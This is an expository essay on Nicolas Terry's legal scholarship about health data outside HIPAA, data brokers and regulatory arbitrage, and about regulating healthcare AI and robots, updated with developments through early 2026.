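When Terry asked Congress in 2016 to protect health information regardless of who held it, he had been writing about the problem for four years. He began with the essay *Protecting Patient Privacy in the Age of Big Data* (2012), in which he proposed gradual additions rather than an overhaul of HIPAA, borrowing from recent plans by the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). His later proposals were more ambitious, and by 2018 he was writing mainly about the apps, software and robots that use the data.

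### Health data outside HIPAA

American law protects health data more strictly than most other personal data. Lawyers call this health privacy exceptionalism, and Terry approved of it. In *Big Data Proxies and Health Privacy Exceptionalism*, Terry (2013) predicted that big data would end this exceptionalism even if HIPAA stayed in force, because a company that could not get a patient's record could build a substitute from less protected sources. The full article came out in 2014, and he presented it to the FTC that July (Indiana University McKinney School of Law, *Professor Nicolas Terry Presents to FTC, IU Medical School*, 2014).

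Terry named three sources of health data. "Laundered" HIPAA data come from a hospital's or insurer's files and are shared legally, for instance after someone has removed the names. Patient-curated data are what people collect about themselves, for example with a fitness tracker. Medically inflected data come from outside health care, such as from purchases or searches, but still reveal something about a person's health.

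Suppose a man uses a supermarket loyalty card to buy glucose tablets, sugar-free sweets and a cream for numb feet. The supermarket sells its sales records to a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. The broker adds his internet searches about blurred vision and puts him on a list of probable diabetics. HIPAA would limit who could see a diabetes diagnosis in his doctor's chart, but it doesn't bind the broker or a shop selling groceries. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but in practice it mostly acts against companies that break their own privacy policies, and this broker has never dealt with the man or promised him anything.

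The Century Foundation's *Strengthening Protection of Patient Medical Data* lists medical purchases, search engines and brokers' inferences from lifestyle data among the things HIPAA does not cover. Terry told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2013 that big data could operate in a "HIPAA-free zone", a phrase he later used before Congress. Indiana University McKinney School of Law's *Professor Terry Talks about "Medically Infected Data" in WSJ Article* (2013) reports the remark but misstates his term in the headline.

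In *Regulatory Disruption and Arbitrage in Health-Care Data Protection*, Terry (2017) traced the gap to Congress's choices. In 1973 a federal advisory committee considered a privacy law covering both government and business but recommended one for federal agencies only, and Congress passed it the next year. Later statutes each covered a single industry, such as video rentals. In 1994 the Institute of Medicine urged that health data be kept confidential "regardless of who holds the data", but Congress ignored that advice when it passed HIPAA two years later.

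Terry used three terms for what happens where a strictly regulated field borders a lightly regulated one. Turbulence is temporary or fairly harmless, while disruption is more serious and lasting. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a business deliberately exploits the difference, according to an article abstract quoted in the blog post *Apps, Privacy and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2016). He thought brokers practised arbitrage. Health apps caused turbulence and disruption because patients moved data between hospital and phone without knowing which rules applied. Clearer rules might be enough for an honest app developer, but a broker that chose its business because of a regulatory gap will probably look for another gap.

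Terry proposed a hybrid remedy that would keep HIPAA, with its "downstream" limits on disclosure, as the main law inside health care. For brokers and apps, he wanted to add "upstream" limits on collection and "point-of-use" limits on what anyone may do with the data. An upstream rule could stop the supermarket from gathering the man's purchases for a health profile, and a point-of-use rule could forbid an insurer to act on the broker's list. Terry admitted that extending protection this way was politically impossible at the time.

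Researchers and hospitals objected that stricter rules would stop useful data from moving, but Terry thought this was a false choice. In *Big Data and Regulatory Arbitrage in Health Care*, Terry (2016) accepted that analysing data could greatly improve care, and criticised profiling and marketing outside it. A harder problem is that medically inflected data have no natural boundary. Nearly everything people buy reveals something about their health, so a law broad enough to cover foot cream would cover much of retail, and health data would no longer be exceptional. A narrower law would leave plenty of data for brokers to use.

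The gap became more dangerous in June 2022, when the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and let states make abortion a crime. Prosecutors could now use a person's search for a clinic as evidence. In *HIPAA v. Dobbs*, Bach and Terry divided the resulting privacy harms into collection, processing, dissemination and invasion, and contrasted the popular idea of HIPAA with what the law actually does. Under HIPAA, even a hospital can hand over records in response to a court order. The Biden administration amended the rules in 2024 to block disclosures for investigations into lawful reproductive care, but a federal judge in Texas struck down most of the amendment in June 2025.

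States have done more than Congress about health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023 and mostly in force since March 2024, is close to what Terry wanted. A company needs consent to collect more health data than a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell health data. The act's definition of health data expressly includes health information inferred from other data and uses the word "proxy", so it could cover the list of probable diabetics. Consumers can sue under the act, but not under a similar law that Nevada passed. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most of which treat data revealing a health condition as sensitive.

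Federal action has been narrower. In 2023 the FTC obtained a $1.5 million penalty from GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had shared users' health information with advertisers. A 2024 statute bars data brokers from selling sensitive data to China and a few other countries, but not to American buyers. Stanford Law School's *Digital Diagnosis* (2025) notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so consumers' protection depends largely on where they live.

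### The new iron triangle

Health policy students learn early about William Kissick's "iron triangle" of access, quality and cost containment. Kissick argued in 1994 that improving one of these makes at least one of the others worse. The Affordable Care Act, for example, gave more people insurance but did little about costs. Terry (2018) proposed a second triangle, of automation, value and empathy, for judging health technology in *Appification, AI, and Healthcare's New Iron Triangle*, which grew out of a lecture at the University of Maryland.

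By automation he meant apps, wearable devices, networked household objects, data analysis, robots and AI. Empathy covered compassion, responsiveness, equity and trust. For value he borrowed a formula from the movement to pay for care by results:

Value = (Quality + Outcomes) / Cost

Under the formula Terry used, a test that finds as many cancers as its rival at half the price has twice the value. The formula cannot produce a number until someone measures quality and outcomes on the same scale, which Terry did not attempt. He used the formula to argue that regulators should ask whether a technology is worth its price compared with the alternatives, as well as whether it is safe. He also counted data protection as part of quality, so an accurate app that leaks its users' records would score lower.

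Terry raised several objections to his own triangle. Empathy could instead be added to Kissick's triangle as a fourth corner, or "quality" could be read broadly enough to include it. He found both ideas attractive but thought neither would show how thoroughly automation was about to change health care. He also questioned whether value and empathy conflict, and decided that safety rarely conflicts with empathy but cost-effectiveness can, when the cheaper treatment is not the one a patient wants. He ultimately called his triangle "more of a conceit" and did not expect it to last as long as Kissick's.

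His answer to the first objection is not very convincing. People want access, quality and low cost for their own sake, which is why trading them off hurts, whereas automation is a means of getting them. The triangle works better as a reminder to ask how a machine affects value and empathy, which is mostly how Terry used it.

Terry applied it to AI diagnosis, because diagnosis by humans left much room for improvement. About 5 percent of American adults who sought outpatient care each year experienced a diagnostic error. In one study, a patient had her spine scanned at ten centres within three weeks, and the radiologists missed 43.6 percent of the findings. Diagnostic errors accounted for 35.2 percent of the money paid on malpractice claims.

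Terry saw little long-term conflict between automation and value if machines came to diagnose better than doctors, apart from data protection. He expected more trouble during the transition. Doctors might ignore a machine's correct diagnosis or miss it among other alerts, early systems might make serious mistakes, and regulators might overreact. He compared such overreaction to the English laws that once required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of large road vehicles. The professions could also resist. Sedasys, an automated anaesthesia machine, had federal approval but left the market after anaesthetists objected.

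The conflict between medical apps and empathy was plainer. Doctors begin diagnosing when a patient walks in, by noticing her complexion, her breathing and how she sits, and this attention may reassure her enough to mention something important. Sensor readings could miss both the physical signs and what she might have mentioned. Terry suspected that convenience would weaken some of patients' objections to medical apps, just as people had stopped asking pedestrians for directions once they had maps on their phones.

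### Regulating AI and robots

In 2016, Terry wrote about the safety and privacy risks of healthcare robots with Drew Simshaw and two robotics researchers, Kris Hauser and Mary Cummings. His 2019 paper, *Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots*, covered the whole field. It began by ranking types of healthcare AI roughly by how soon they would replace human work.

| Order | Kind of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
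| 1 | Administrative | Booking, billing and note-taking |
| 2 | Custodial | Driverless laundry carts |
| 3 | Apps, wearables and chatbots | Software that asks about symptoms and suggests a remedy or a doctor |
| 4 | Caregiving | Robots that lift people or keep them company |
| 5 | Research and education | Searching clinical data for new drugs |
| 6 | Clinical data analysis | Predicting readmission from hospital records |
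| 7 | Imaging and pathology | Reading scans for cancer or stroke |
| 8 | Predictive diagnosis | Early warning of kidney disease |
| 9 | Procedures | Autonomous surgery |

He warned against reading too much into the order. An AI that replaces a medical procedure is not necessarily practising medicine, and a robot food cart may not be safe even if the cart it replaced was.

Terry then examined six existing controls on health technology, beginning with device regulation and licensure. In 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal scans. The software is legally a device because it is intended for diagnosis, one of the purposes listed in a definition broad enough to include tongue depressors. The FDA reviews a product at one point in time, and the AI it had approved by 2019 was "locked", so any later change might need another review. A system that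 keeps learning may later give different answers from those the agency tested. The FDA also does not regulate the practice of medicine, so it has little say over how work is divided between doctors and machines.

Diagnosing disease is the practice of medicine in most states, but the licensing statutes tend to refer to a "person", so they may not cover software that diagnoses. A board can examine a doctor, require her to keep confidences and suspend her if she does not, but these powers can't easily be applied to an algorithm. Licensing the manufacturer instead would conflict with the law in some states, which forbid companies to practise medicine. Lawyers could argue that the doctor or hospital using the software is the one practising, but that argument becomes less convincing as the software makes more of the decision.

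The 2016 law that removed some wellness software from the device category also exempted some software that supports professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Terry pointed out that better AI would be less likely to qualify, because its reasoning would be harder to follow. He described, but did not endorse, a compromise modelled on nurse practitioners, who work under a doctor's supervision in some states. He thought boards might use such rules to protect doctors' incomes.

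The other four controls also had gaps. If a hospital's robot happens to record patients while moving laundry, HIPAA probably protects the recording, but probably not if someone buys the same robot for home use. Reimbursement determines which technologies hospitals can afford, but insurers may want strong evidence of cost-effectiveness before paying for AI. Some insurers also collect lifestyle data that could help them avoid sick customers.

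Companies that sell bad products can lose business. Terry's main example was IBM's Watson, which reportedly recommended erroneous cancer treatments and lost customers. Only a year earlier, he had cited Watson's diagnosis of a rare leukaemia as a sign of what was coming. He doubted that market pressure would restrain every company, though, because Google and Amazon could pay for health projects with money from their other businesses. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had lost $368 million in 2017.

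Litigation raised questions close to Terry's early work on malpractice and product liability. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient was injured during his surgeon's first robotic prostate operation without an experienced supervisor, and later died. Washington's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the doctor. Terry expected AI to shift more of the cost of injuries from doctors to hospitals and developers. Courts would first have to decide whether software is a product, since the leading definition refers to "tangible personal property". Full FDA approval also blocks many state claims against a device's maker.

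Terry proposed abandoning or supplementing "device" and "practice of medicine" as the tests for AI, and discussed five requirements to put in their place:

- **Quality and safety**, including the quality of the data used for training.
- **Efficacy and cost-effectiveness**, judged against existing treatments. He suggested that the same evidence could guide taxes on machines that displace many workers and improve care only slightly.
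- **Modern data protection**, with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation as the leading model.
- **Empathy and social cues**, including whether a machine should reveal that it is not human and how far it should imitate compassion.
- **Equity and transparency**, so that AI does not discriminate and people can question its decisions.

He preferred to have a single regulator oversee AI in every industry and apply one general privacy law. This was a marked change from 2017, when he defended special treatment for health data. He now thought that separate regimes encouraged regulatory arbitrage, and regretted that California's new privacy act left out data already under HIPAA. He acknowledged that the European model conflicts with AI development, because it requires companies to collect as little data as possible, while developers want as much as they can get. He hoped that techniques for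 training AI without pooling everyone's records would help.

Terry also wanted to replace the choice between "safe" and "unsafe" with a broader judgement, in which one product might need more safety and another more transparency. This is sensible for setting conditions on a product's use. But a regulator must still decide whether to allow the product on the market, and Terry gave little guidance on what to do with a system that makes very accurate diagnoses but cannot provide reasons for them.

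Events since then have mostly gone against his larger proposal. The FDA has kept and adapted the device category. In 2022 it ended a pilot scheme for certifying software companies, and that December Congress let it approve a developer's plan for future changes along with the product, which partly solves the problem of AI that learns. In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance on decision-support software and wearables. No single AI regulator exists. Terry's predicted order of replacement was right about note-taking, which AI now does for many doctors, but wrong about caregiving robots. These are still rare, while software for reading scans makes up most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised.

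States have moved in opposite directions on licensure. Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy in August 2025, and since January 2026 California has forbidden developers to imply that a chatbot holds a health-care licence. The same month, Utah began a trial in which AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, after an initial period of human review. This came sooner than Terry expected in 2018, when he thought AI would take primary responsibility for some medical tasks within two or three decades. Courts have also begun to address his question of whether software is a product, though in a case about a boy's suicide rather than medical advice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. She treated the app's design as a product, but not the ideas it expressed. Courts had drawn a similar distinction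 for books when Terry wrote about medical websites in 1999.
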